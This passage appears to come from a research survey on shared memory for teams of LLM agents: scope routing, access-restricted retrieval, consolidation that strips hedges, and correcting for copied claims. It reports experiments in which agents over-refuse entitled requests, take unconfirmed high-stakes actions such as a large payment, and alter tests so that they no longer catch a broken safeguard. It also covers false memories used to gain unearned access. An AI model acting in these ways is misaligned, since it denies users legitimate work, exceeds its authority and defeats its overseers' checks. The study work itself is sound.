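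Search respected scope boundaries much better in a second experiment. An agent wrote 40 facts for its own fleet, and three agents in the fleet and two outside it searched for each one. Those inside found the fact in 117 of 120 searches, and those outside found it in none of 80. Margalit and colleagues don't explain the difference between this result and the 44%, so neither is a safe estimate of how often search crosses a scope boundary. In a separate test of eight facts, each one appeared in the first search after the write had finished, typically within a second, so both errors and corrections can reach the rest of a fleet almost at once.

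The contradiction test wrote two conflicting values for each of 100 facts, once in sequence and once at the same moment, for a total of 200 pairs. The service stored both values in only 90 pairs, and in all 90 it marked the older entry as outdated. A near-duplicate filter, which runs before the contradiction check, rejected 206 of the 400 writes. In the machine part example, this filter could reject the datasheet note as a repeat of the web page's figure. The harness's repetitive wording probably caused some of the rejections, but Margalit and colleagues don't separate these from the rest. Even when the contradiction check works, it marks the older entry as outdated, so a late copy of the false value could displace the true one.

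To test provenance, the harness wrote 50 chains of four entries, each naming the entry it derived from. It later traced every chain back to its start and found the right writer at every step. This is the study's clearest positive result, but the harness supplied the links itself, so the test shows only that the service preserves a declared origin. It does not show what happens when an agent restates a claim without declaring where it came from.

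Three of the five researchers work for Caura.ai, and the same group built both the service and the harness. They call the work a self-evaluation and say that an independent replication would be stronger evidence, but they published unflattering results and the request logs behind their figures. The tests didn't compare the service with a competing system, and they used a single account, so they couldn't check whether one customer can read another's memory.

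### What a working restriction costs

*GateMem* measures what agents lose when retrieval takes access rules into account. It has 91 long invented episodes set in hospitals, offices, schools and households. In each episode, an average of 13 people share one assistant. Across the episodes, people ask the assistant 2,218 questions. Some are legitimate requests, some are requests for information that the person isn't allowed to have, and some are attempts to recover information that someone has asked the assistant to delete.

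The benchmark compares three basic ways of supplying the history: all of it at once, plain retrieval, and retrieval that also uses data on the requester and the access rules. These are the results with GPT-5.4 in two of the four settings.

| Setting | Method | Legitimate requests answered in full | Failures to protect restricted information | Failures to forget deleted information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
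| Medical | Whole history | 91.4% | 10.4% | 2.3% |
| Medical | Plain retrieval | 64.8% | 25.0% | 7.9% |
| Medical | Rule-aware retrieval | 37.1% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| Office | Whole history | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% |
| Office | Plain retrieval | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% |
| Office | Rule-aware retrieval | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% |

In the medical episodes, rule-aware retrieval more than halved the failures to protect restricted information, but it also cut the share of legitimate requests answered in full from about 65% to 37%. In one case, it refused to show a pharmacist a current medication card that the pharmacist was entitled to see. In the office episodes, it reduced failures without reducing full answers to legitimate requests, so how much useful information a restriction withholds depends heavily on the setting. An LLM graded the answers, and its grades closely matched human annotators' grades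 on a sample. *GateMem* judges answers against what people said in the episode, so it shows how often access rules remove useful evidence, but not how often they stop a false claim from spreading.

Kim and colleagues tested restricting what agents see by task instead of by permission. Their shared repository, Multi-Agent Transactive Memory, stores sequences of actions that agents used to complete tasks. Access to it raised the average success rate of 34 models from 47% to 55% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, and from 18% to 20% on WebArena, which tests web navigation. On ALFWorld, adding a reranker trained to predict which records would help raised the rate to 64%. The reranker's inputs included benchmark scores of the agent that produced each record, so it could learn to prefer records from some agents over others.

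Kim and colleagues then limited what agents could retrieve. On ALFWorld, agents with access to the whole repository succeeded in 64.6% of tasks, compared with 63.1% when they could retrieve only records from the same type of task and 59.9% when they could retrieve only those from other types. On 47 WebArena tasks, the corresponding rates were 29.8%, 27.7% and 19.2%. Kim and colleagues conclude that restricting retrieval excludes useful records. The evidence for this is weak, since the difference between full access and same-type retrieval was four tasks out of 274 on ALFWorld and one out of 47 on WebArena.

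The repository is also an easier case than a store of factual claims. It holds only runs that the benchmark had scored as successful, which kept out most bad material. Kim and colleagues did not test producers that deliberately contribute harmful records. Opening a store to everyone looks safer when something outside the store has already checked each entry.

### Teaching a router what to share

*Learning to Share* (Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) tested an open store whose entries had no such check. Three teams of agents work on the same task in parallel, and after each step a small language model decides whether to put the result in a common memory. The other teams see a summary of 15 to 20 words and can open the full output, but an agent that reads only the summary does not see the work behind the claim.

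With GPT-5.1 as the agents' model, the four versions performed as follows on two sets of tasks, AssistantBench and GAIA.

| What enters the common memory | AssistantBench score | GAIA score | Average time per AssistantBench task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No common memory | 24.0% | 47.9% | 1,389 seconds |
| Every step | 23.0% | 44.2% | 784 seconds |
| Steps chosen by a prompted LLM | 25.7% | 45.8% | 856 seconds |
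| Steps chosen by the trained model | 26.7% | 49.1% | 882 seconds |

Sharing every step saved the most time on AssistantBench but lowered accuracy on both sets. The trained model raised accuracy, although its lead over no memory on GAIA was two tasks out of 165. With Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, the gain on GAIA was larger, from 24.8% to 30.4%. The trained model was not very selective, since it admitted 85% of steps on AssistantBench.

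Fioresi and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens decisions that lead to a reward. The credit for admitting an entry is

credit = A + β, if an agent opened the entry and the run scored above zero; otherwise credit = A

A measures how well the run did compared with other runs on the same task, and β is a fixed bonus. A separate penalty discourages the model from admitting everything. As with Simsek's Memory Worth score, a false entry can earn credit from a successful run. Here it could even earn the bonus in a run that got only part of the answer right, since AssistantBench awards partial marks. Fioresi and colleagues call the shared steps "verified", but the model that admits them sees only the task, the step and the summaries already stored, and it can't revise or delete an entry later. Each memory lasts for only one task, which limits the damage.

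### Corrections that stop at a boundary

In a store that lasts longer, someone eventually has to correct an entry that has already spread. Narrow routing reduces the number of agents that see the error, but it can also keep the correction from reaching the agents that saw it. On MemClaw, an agent with trust level 1 can write to its own fleet but needs level 3 to write to another. If F has level 1 and finds out about the purchasing agents' mistake, it can't put the datasheet figure where they would see it. The service also requires level 3 to hand an entry to another agent, even one in the same fleet, which Margalit and colleagues consider too strict for routine sharing.

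Withdrawing the original entry may not be enough either. *Always-On Agents* points out that a retraction has to reach every copy derived from the entry, across every agent that read it, and that studies of shared memory rarely test this. If purchasing agents have copied "90 °C" into private notes, an engineering agent cannot find or delete those notes.

*Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) proposes a retriever that prioritizes memories that are still valid under the team's current consensus. This should help when a team has changed its mind and an individual agent's notes are out of date. In the example, however, the purchasing team's consensus is 90 °C. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that access control alone cannot solve such problems, and that a shared store also needs a record of disagreements and a final arbiter,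 either a person or an explicit procedure. It presents this as an untested design hypothesis.

An agent without access to an entry may not learn that a disagreement exists. Since the fix to direct fetches, MemClaw returns "not found" for a forbidden request so that it doesn't reveal whether the entry exists. This is a sensible way to protect a secret, but it means a purchasing agent checking the 90 °C figure can't tell whether a datasheet is hidden or doesn't exist.

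## How does summarising change a stored claim?

An agent that retrieves an entry reads the stored wording, which may differ from what the writing agent observed. In many systems, an LLM condenses new material into short facts, stores them, and rewrites them as more material arrives. This process, called consolidation, can make a claim sound more certain or more general than its source.

Consolidation saves space in the context window, and merging duplicates can help retrieval. If an LLM merged the five 90 °C notes in the machine part example into one, a top-five search could also return the datasheet note.

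### From a remark to a stored fact

Consolidation usually works as it does in Mem0, where an LLM extracts facts, compares them with similar entries, and then adds, updates or deletes entries. Hu and colleagues also describe systems that merge similar entries, combine clusters of entries, or condense everything into one summary.

Suppose that agent A's working notes said more about the web page than the entry in the earlier examples did. Four rewrites could then produce the following:

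| Step | Text after the step | What the step removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's working notes | A reseller's page from 2021 says the part is reportedly rated to 90 °C for short periods | Nothing yet |
| Extraction | According to a reseller in 2021, the part is rated to 90 °C for short periods | The hedge |
| Update of an older entry | As of 2021, the part is rated to 90 °C for short periods | The source |
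| Merge with agent B's restatement | The part is rated to 90 °C for short periods | The date |
| Summary of all entries on the part | The part is rated to 90 °C and weighs 40 g | The scope |

Each version is close to the one before it, but the reseller never made the claim in the last row. An agent that plans to run the part at 85 °C all day would find support in that row but not in the first. Without the date, it also can't tell whether a newer datasheet has replaced the figure.

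Merging can also remove a disagreement. An LLM that combined the web page's figure with the datasheet's might write "rated to 70–90 °C", which neither source supports. Hu and colleagues warn that consolidation can similarly remove rare exceptions. If a store holds five wrong notes and one right one, consolidation could remove the right one as an exception.

In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) measured how often stored memories contain claims that the source conversation doesn't support. They checked 400 unedited memories, which LLMs had written from two collections of long conversations, against relevant passages from the earlier conversation. Between 17% and 21% of the memories lacked adequate support in those passages. LLMs made most of these judgements, but human reviewers agreed with them on 96% of a sample.

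In one case, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had supportive friends. In the stored memory, she was building the academy with her friends' support. Each part of the memory had some basis in the conversation, but the LLM had turned a hope into an activity and linked two unrelated facts.

### How agents respond to confident wording

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested how such changes affect decisions. An LLM agent controlled access to resources that each required one of four clearance levels: viewer, editor, admin or owner. It could grant, deny or escalate a request. An invented user, Alice, was a viewer, but the agent's memory described her as an admin.

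Kwon first gave three stores the false claim in five wordings, such as a casual message that Alice had been "bumped up to admin yesterday". Mem0 and LangMem (a memory library made by LangChain) turned all five into plain statements of fact. The third store, a control that saved each message word for word with its speaker, did not do this to any of them.

The messages Kwon calls hedged contain no words such as "probably" or "reportedly". The test counted an entry as changed if it asserted Alice's clearance without attributing the claim to anyone. The result therefore shows that the two products left out who made the claim, but it is weaker evidence about whether they remove expressions of doubt.

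A smaller test of Zep, a service that stores facts in a graph with dates, used real hedges. When a message said that someone was "probably an admin", Zep did not store this as a fact in any of 12 cases. However, it stored a rumoured promotion as a fact in 11 of 12 cases. Zep also kept the original message, but an agent could still retrieve the unhedged version.

Kwon then put the claim directly into the agent's prompt in different wordings. These are the shares of requests that the agent wrongly granted:

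| Wording of the false claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Statement credited to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Statement falsely credited to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Reportedly" an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
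| "Probably" an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An agent that takes the claim at face value scores 81%, a figure determined by the mix of requests. Naming a source made little difference except on Haiku, while most expressions of doubt made a large difference. The stated source also had no effect in a second task, in which an agent approved expenses against an inflated budget. When Alice really was an admin but a confidently worded memory listed her as a viewer, the three models tested denied all her legitimate requests, so the agents were not simply inclined to say yes.

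The hedge "reportedly" in the machine part example had no effect on four of the five models. Sonnet usually noted in its reasoning that nobody had verified the clearance, but granted the request anyway. Kwon separately tested GPT-5.4, a stronger model, which wrongly granted only 5% of requests across three hearsay wordings. Better models may therefore give such words more weight.

The retriever is unlikely to help distinguish hedged claims from plain ones. In the embedding model Kwon used, hedged versions of the claim were about as close to the plain statement as a confident paraphrase was. A similarity search would therefore rank "reportedly rated to 90 °C" and "rated to 90 °C" about the same.

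### Facts that were true once

A stored fact can also mislead because it has gone out of date. Kwon wrote four conversations in which someone mentions early on that Alice is an admin before the talk turns to other things. In one version, someone says later in the same conversation that she has lost the promotion. Mem0 and LangMem both updated their entries, and the agent wrongly granted none of the 16 requests.

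In the other version, she lost the promotion outside the conversation, so neither product stored a correction. The agent then wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Consolidation can thus remove an outdated fact, but only if the correction reaches the software that does the rewriting. In a store divided into scopes, the correction may never reach that software.

### Labels, warnings and a second source

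Kwon also tested several remedies. Labelling the clearance as unverified reduced wrong grants from 77% to 18% on Sonnet and to 33% on Haiku, but only to 71% on Llama, and had no effect on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen. But when the stored clearance was correct, the label led Haiku to escalate 74% of requests that it could have decided.

A stronger instruction told the agent not to trust the memory and to escalate any decision that depended on it. This stopped the wrong grants, but all five models also escalated every request when the memory was correct. The instruction therefore made the memory useless, and it did not help the agents tell good entries from bad ones.

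Giving the agent a directory with the true clearances worked much better. The three models tested made the right decision every time, even when the memory was false. Kwon designed the directory to be reliable, so the test doesn't show what happens when the second source is outdated or copied from the first.

Kwon also reduced errors at the writing stage by telling the extracting LLM to keep hedges and attributions instead of turning tentative claims into settled facts. Wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and agents could still act on facts that the speaker had stated confidently. An attacker could get around this by stating a false claim confidently.

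The study has one author and uses small sets of hand-built scenarios. The models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers, so the percentages describe these scenarios and can't be used to estimate error rates in real systems. Three of the five main models date from 2024. The finding that wording mattered more than the stated source is better supported than any single figure because it held across the models and in both tasks.

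### Notes that broaden an instruction

Losing the words "for short periods" in the machine part example changed which situations the claim covered. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, studied the same kind of loss in notes about what users want. They distinguish writing errors, where a note covers more situations than the original exchange did, from reading errors, where an agent applies a memory beyond the situations it covers.

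An agent can broaden a claim when it writes a note, or make an error when it later reads the note. To separate these two problems, one experiment gave agents either their own notes or a raw transcript of the same exchange. A transcript can't broaden the exchange it records, so any harm it causes comes from an error in reading.

The agents first did minor coding chores, such as deleting a to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session it faced a simulated task with serious consequences, where a look at the details gave a reason to ask the user first. These are the shares of runs in which agents went ahead without asking, across 100 scenarios from everyday life:

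| Model | No memory | Raw transcript | Agent's own note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

For the first three models, the notes did far more harm than the transcripts, which suggests that the errors arose when the notes were written. An LLM judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. One note from Sonnet 4.6 turned permission to delete some benchmark results into a general rule against asking for confirmation. In one scenario, the agent sent a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account in all ten trials with that note and in none without it.

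For Opus 4.8, the transcript was as harmful as the note, so keeping the exact words would not have helped. Even notes the judge rated fairly narrow led to many unsafe actions. Checking a note's text is therefore a poor way to predict what an agent will do with it.

Another experiment showed errors in writing notes more clearly. Agents spent ten sessions correctly updating outdated software tests, then encountered correct tests that had caught a broken safeguard, such as a faulty permission check. In 82% of runs with its own notes, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 1% of runs with transcripts and 3% without memory.

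Liang and colleagues scripted the exchanges and chose later tasks to which the instruction did not apply, so the rates don't show how often this happens in normal use. The software loaded each memory automatically, without a search. Five of the six models were Anthropic's Claude models. The sixth, GPT-5.6, wrote a standing rule in only 15% of its notes on confirmation, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, but its notes still increased unsafe actions. The study did not test memory shared between users, where one person's permission could affect work for someone else.

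### Loss over repeated rewrites

Long-running systems rewrite the same memories many times. Liu and Zhao followed memories from extraction through four rounds of rewriting and counted changes to an event's time or status, such as when a plan was recorded as something that had already happened.

| Writing model | Change | At extraction | By round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | Time | 8.4% | 69.7% |
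| Gemma-4-31B | Status | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Time | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Status | 12.0% | 92.6% |

The settings and the sets of memories also changed between rounds, so Liu and Zhao don't attribute the whole increase to rewriting.

Rewriting a memory can also lose information suddenly. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of this, which it calls context collapse, in which an LLM rewrote its entire memory after every task. By step 60, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the model scored with no memory. This is a single case with one memory method, so it doesn't show how common such collapses are.

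A length limit can remove a fact even when every rewrite preserves it. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a summary that included a user's favourite skincare brand. As the summary grew from 340 words in session 8 to 1,255 in session 30, the line about the brand moved from 40% to 93% of the way through. Over the next five sessions, the summary exceeded its limit and the software cut text from the end, including the brand. By session 50, the only line about skincare concerned the user's niece.

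Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, ran a more controlled test. They chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory and had it write lessons from the correct solutions. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy on those same puzzles fell from 100% to 52.6% by the tenth round. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds. The solutions were correct in both versions, so the drop in accuracy came from how the model updated its memory.

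Stronger models had the same problem. GPT-5.5, with full control over its own memory, rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48%. These memories held lessons about solving puzzles, so the results apply only indirectly to factual claims. However, one cause of the decline is that lessons lose the conditions under which they hold, and a temperature rating can lose its conditions in the same way.

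Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, give a lower limit on the errors that any compressed memory must cause when it holds less information than a question requires:

error rate ≥ (H − B − 1) / log₂ N

H is the uncertainty, in bits, about the answer once the question is known, B is the number of bits of information in the memory, and N is the number of possible answers. If 1,024 answers are equally likely, H is 10 bits. A memory with only 4 bits would then lead to a wrong answer at least half the time, since (10 − 4 − 1)/10 = 0.5.

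Even a short text holds far more than 10 bits, so this limit rarely explains why a particular fact disappears. The more practical problem is that the LLM drops details before agents ask their questions, so it may remove one they later need. If nobody keeps the original, the LLM can't restore that detail.

### What consolidation can improve

The same experiments also show benefits. In a simulated online shop, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that lessons from eight earlier tasks raised an agent's success rate from 20% to 64%. The gain had disappeared by 128 tasks, so continued updating was more of a problem than summarising itself.

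Consolidation can also correct a hasty conclusion. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated household that ran out of steps while looking for an apple and a potato. After later searches found both kinds of object, the agent's memory was revised to explain the early failures by the number of steps that searching takes. In the same simulation, advice about using a desk lamp gained support from tasks with different objects, while the details of one errand with a remote control faded. These are individual cases, and the study doesn't report how often such changes occur.

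Storing less to avoid distortion is also risky. Liu and Zhao gave models a correct memory, a distorted one or none, then asked questions written to depend on that single memory. The failure rate was 84 to 93 percentage points higher with a distorted memory than with the correct one, and 93 to nearly 100 points higher with no memory. The design of the questions partly explains why the effects are so large.

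Small edits can retain more detail than full rewrites. Zhang, Hu and colleagues propose a method that keeps memory as a list of separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or harmed. An LLM suggests a few new or changed items, and ordinary software merges them into the list, so no step rewrites the whole memory. The method beat the alternatives by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and cut memory update time by 86.9%. A false item can still survive unchanged, because the method preserves whatever is in the list.

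### Keeping the original record

A store can also keep the raw record alongside the summary. Colaco and Lahjouji recommend keeping original episodes in a cheap tier, where agents can always recover them, and summaries of whatever proves reusable in a second tier. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes an unalterable log of raw observations as a reference for detecting drift. In the machine part example, agents could recover "reportedly" and "for short periods" from such a log, but it would also preserve the web page's false figure.

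When Zhang, Lin and colleagues let agents choose between keeping raw episodes and summarising them, the agents mostly kept the episodes and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise. Turning summarising off altogether worked equally well. The researchers don't consider raw episodes a lasting solution, though, because the history keeps growing and agents find it hard to combine lessons from many separate records.

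Keeping the original wording also helps only if the agent takes it into account. In Kwon's tests, the word-for-word store protected Sonnet without any added label, but the other four models granted as many requests as they did with Mem0.

A summary's links to its sources can also be incomplete. In Liu and Zhao's audit, the passages that the writing LLM had cited did not sufficiently support 42.5% of memories in one collection and 51% in the other. A wider search of the conversation found enough support for about 60% of those memories. An agent that checked only the cited passages would therefore find too little support for many memories that the full conversation supports.

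## How much evidence do many copies of a claim provide?

A copy adds almost no evidence to what its source already provided, because an agent that copies a claim would have written the same thing whether or not the claim was true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, can be used to calculate how large an error an agent can make by counting copies as separate reports.

### Bayes' rule for six notes

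For two competing hypotheses, the rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable a report is under each hypothesis. Suppose the machine part's true rating is either 90 °C or 70 °C, and an agent with no evidence gives them odds of 1 to 1. Suppose a web page like the one agent A read has a 60% chance of stating 90 °C if that is the true rating and a 20% chance if it isn't. A page that states 90 °C then has a likelihood ratio of 3 (60/20) in favour of 90 °C. If a datasheet has a 90% chance of stating 70 °C when that is the true rating and a 10% chance when it isn't, one that states 70 °C has a ratio of 9 (90/10) in favour of 70 °C.

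An agent that treats the five 90 °C notes as separate reports multiplies 3 by itself five times and gets 243. The odds are then 243 to 9, which makes the false value about 96% likely. But this multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent once the true rating is fixed. B had already read A's note, so the right ratio for B's note is

P(B writes 90 | A wrote 90, rating is 90) / P(B writes 90 | A wrote 90, rating is 70)

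B restated the note without checking it, so both probabilities are 1 and their ratio is also 1. The same applies to C, D and E. The five notes together therefore have a ratio of 3, which makes the odds 3 to 9 and the false value 25% likely.

These figures depend on the assumed ratios. A second web page with an independent source for 90 °C would make the odds even, at 9 to 9, and a third would make 90 °C 75% likely. A majority can therefore be good evidence when its members don't share a source.

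Copying doesn't count against a claim either. If B, C, D and E had restated the datasheet note instead, the store would hold five notes for 70 °C and one for 90 °C. Counting each source once would still give odds of 3 to 9, so 70 °C would remain the better answer.

A claim made by independent sources can still be false. Even with the correct count, the datasheet in this example has a one in four chance of being wrong. Adding independent sources also makes the majority less reliable if each source is more likely to be wrong than right. If three such sources each have a 60% chance of stating the wrong one of two figures, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time. With five, it is wrong about 68% of the time.

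### Reports that are partly independent

Agents may also copy most claims and check a few. Suppose B copies A's note 80% of the time and otherwise finds its own web page, which is as reliable as A's. B then writes 90 °C with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 if that is the true rating, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 if it isn't. The ratio is about 1.095. If C, D and E behave the same way, the five notes have a combined ratio of about 4.3, and the false value is 32% likely instead of 25%.

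When nobody knows how the copying works, a measured correlation can take its place. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish for the number of independent reports that would carry the same weight:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of reports and r is the average correlation between their errors. Five reports count as five when r is 0 and as one when r is 1. When r is 0.9, they count as 5 / 4.6, or about 1.09 reports. A hundred reports with the same correlation would count as about 1.11, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

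The formula comes from the variance of an average and assumes that every pair of reports is about equally correlated. Estimating r requires many questions with known answers, so five notes about one temperature aren't enough. The formula also treats all reports as equally good, so it can't give a datasheet the extra weight it deserves over a web page.

### Finding copies by their shared mistakes

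Researchers who combined data from websites faced this problem long before agents had shared memories. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions two false reports that spread across web sources, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a story about a second bankruptcy of United Airlines. Sites rarely say where they got their data, so *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a way to infer copying from the data alone.

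Their method relies on shared mistakes. Two careful sources will often agree because they are both right, but independent sources should seldom make the same error because there are many ways to be wrong. If each source gets an item wrong with probability ε and there are n possible false values, two independent sources give the same true value with probability (1 − ε)² and the same false value with probability ε²/n.

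In their main test on real data, Dong and colleagues set ε to 0.2 and n to 100, and assumed that a copier takes 80% of its values from its source. With these settings, the evidence works out as follows:

| What two sources do on one item | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give the same true value | 64% | 76.8% | × 1.2 |
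| Give the same false value | 0.04% | 16% | × 400 |
| Give different values | 35.96% | 7.19% | × 0.2 |

If the initial probability of copying is 20%, ten shared true values raise it to about 61%, while a single shared false value raises it to about 99%.

To use this, the software first needs to identify which values are false, which is the problem it is trying to solve. It therefore starts by estimating which sources copy, gives copied values less weight, and picks the most likely true values. It then uses those values to estimate the copying again, and repeats the process until the results stop changing. A copied value keeps some weight because the copier may have checked it. In one worked example, three sources agree on a value and each pair has a 40% chance of being linked by copying, so the value gets 2.08 votes instead of 3.

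Discounting copies may not be enough to find the right answer. Suppose the software correctly identified B, C, D and E as copying from A, but counted each copy as 0.2 votes because copiers were assumed to find 20% of their values independently. 90 °C would still win by 1.8 votes (1 + 4 × 0.2) to one. Dong and colleagues therefore also weight each source by its estimated accuracy.

Dong and colleagues tested a method that allows for copying between sources. They used author lists from 877 online bookstores, covering 1,263 books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Plain voting found the right authors for 71% of those 100. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, also taking each bookstore's accuracy into account raised it to 87%, and treating similar author lists as partial agreement raised it to 89%. The bookstores that others copied most weren't the best sources. A vote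 among only the ten bookstores with the largest number of likely copiers got 58% of the books right.

Weighting sources by accuracy can work worse than plain voting if the software treats copiers as independent. This happened in simulations where most sources were copiers. A source with many copies appears to agree with the consensus, so the software rates it as accurate and gives its errors more weight.

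The method assumes that a source's errors on different items are unrelated, that copying between one pair of sources is independent of copying between another, and that sources don't copy in circles. In simulations that broke these assumptions, the results barely changed. The amount of data matters more, because the results become less accurate and less stable when sources have few items in common. The method might detect copying between two agents that have both written about hundreds of parts, but it would not between two that have only one temperature in common. A memory service with enough data could run such a check both before it stores a claim and when an agent retrieves one.

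### Double counting in networks

Circular copying is common in a shared store, because agents can read claims that came from their own earlier notes. Engineers who combine readings from sensor networks call the resulting double counting "data incest". Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks*, explain it with restaurant reviews. One customer posts a poor rating, which influences another customer to do the same. The first customer takes the second rating as confirmation and posts another poor one. The site now shows three poor ratings, which count the first customer's original meal more than once.

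The same could happen with the machine part. Agent A reads the web page and puts the odds at 3 to 1 for 90 °C. Agent B restates A's note, and A later retrieves B's version and counts it as a new report. Although A has learned nothing new, it now puts the odds at 9 to 1, which is as much confidence as the datasheet would justify for 70 °C.

Hamdi and Krishnamurthy give an algorithm that a network administrator applies to remove the double counting before passing a combined belief on to the agents. It treats the same agent at different times as separate points in a graph, with an arrow wherever information passed from one point to another. The graph has no loops because information can travel only forward in time. The administrator has to know the graph, and can remove the double counting exactly only if the graph meets a certain condition. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy don't address networks that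 the administrator doesn't know, such as a shared store without a record of which entry led to which.

Engineers also have a method for cases where they can't trace the shared information. Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues, in *Decentralized Data Fusion*, call this tracing cumbersome or even impossible in general, and point to a rule called covariance intersection. For two estimates of a single quantity, with variances P₁ and P₂, the combined variance P is given by

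1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. The usual rule for independent estimates leaves out the weights and simply adds 1/P₁ and 1/P₂.

Suppose two sensors each estimate a temperature with a variance of 4. The usual rule gives a combined variance of 2, which implies more certainty than either estimate alone, while covariance intersection gives 4. The correct variance is 4 if both estimates came from the same measurement, so the usual rule would be overconfident. If the measurements were separate, 2 is correct and covariance intersection discards half the information. Covariance intersection doesn't need a record of who copied whom, but it does need an accurate variance for each estimate, and LLM agents rarely attach anything like that to a note.

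*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) shows that data incest (counting the same evidence more than once) can arise when LLM agents update their beliefs at different times. It also proves that a sequence of idealised agents can settle on one answer and stop learning, even if no agent counts evidence twice.

Suppose each agent sees what earlier agents concluded but not what they read. Two agents read separate web pages that favour 90 °C by 3 to 1, and both report 90 °C. A third agent reads a page that favours 70 °C by 3 to 1. Together, the three pages still favour 90 °C by 9 to 3, so the third agent also reports 90 °C, and later agents can't tell that its page favoured 70 °C. In the model, this happens even when each agent can see the last few agents' observations. A store that keeps only conclusions can lose evidence in the same way.

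### Grouping memories by source

Lin and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a shared memory system called Correlation-Aware Memory Arbitration (CAMA). It starts with ten retrieved entries, which a trained neural network sorts into at most six groups representing the underlying pieces of evidence. An entry can be split between groups. The network uses the question, the text of all the entries and any recorded links between them, but the links alone don't determine the groups.

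CAMA measures how strongly each group is present by its best-matching entry, so further copies don't make a group stronger. It then turns these strengths into shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1, and calculates

effective number of sources = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

This is the formula for the setting that Lin and colleagues used. If the network put all five 90 °C notes in one group and the datasheet note in another, each group would have a share of 0.5, and the effective number would be 2. If it wrongly counted the five copies as separate pieces of evidence, the effective number would be 6.

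To choose an answer, CAMA averages the support for each candidate within each group, multiplies that average by the group's strength and reliability, and adds up the results across groups. The datasheet can therefore outweigh the web page, no matter how many copies of the web page there are.

None of this helps if the copies have crowded the datasheet note out of the search results. CAMA can take up to three further steps to look for missing evidence. It can search again with a reworded question, or follow a recorded link from an entry to its parent, which may reveal that two entries share a source. It can stop early once it has enough independent evidence and one answer is clearly ahead. Lin and colleagues trained this part of CAMA with a reward for correct answers, a penalty for wrong ones and a small penalty for each extra step.

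They tested CAMA on three memory benchmarks, to which they had added paraphrases and summaries of existing entries as well as new independent evidence. These are the results on MemoryAgentBench, which includes facts that change over time, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model:

| Method | Correct minority recovered | Answers changed by added copies | Accuracy gained from independent evidence | Cases resolved after too little initial evidence |
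| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority voting | 33.5% | 44.8% | 4.7 points | 4.9% |
| Plain RAG | 38.7% | 41.2% | 5.8 points | 5.3% |
| Mem0 | 49.6% | 24.1% | 13.7 points | 11.2% |
| MADAM-RAG | 60.7% | 15.3% | 19.4 points | 14.1% |
| CAMA | 71.2% | 7.8% | 25.1 points | 36.2% |

The "correct minority" column covers cases where copied entries for a wrong answer outnumbered independent entries for the right one. MADAM-RAG, the strongest competing method, uses several agents to work through conflicting evidence. CAMA also led on the other two benchmarks, where it recovered the correct answer in 67.4% and 62.1% of these cases, compared with 36.9% and 33.4% for plain RAG.

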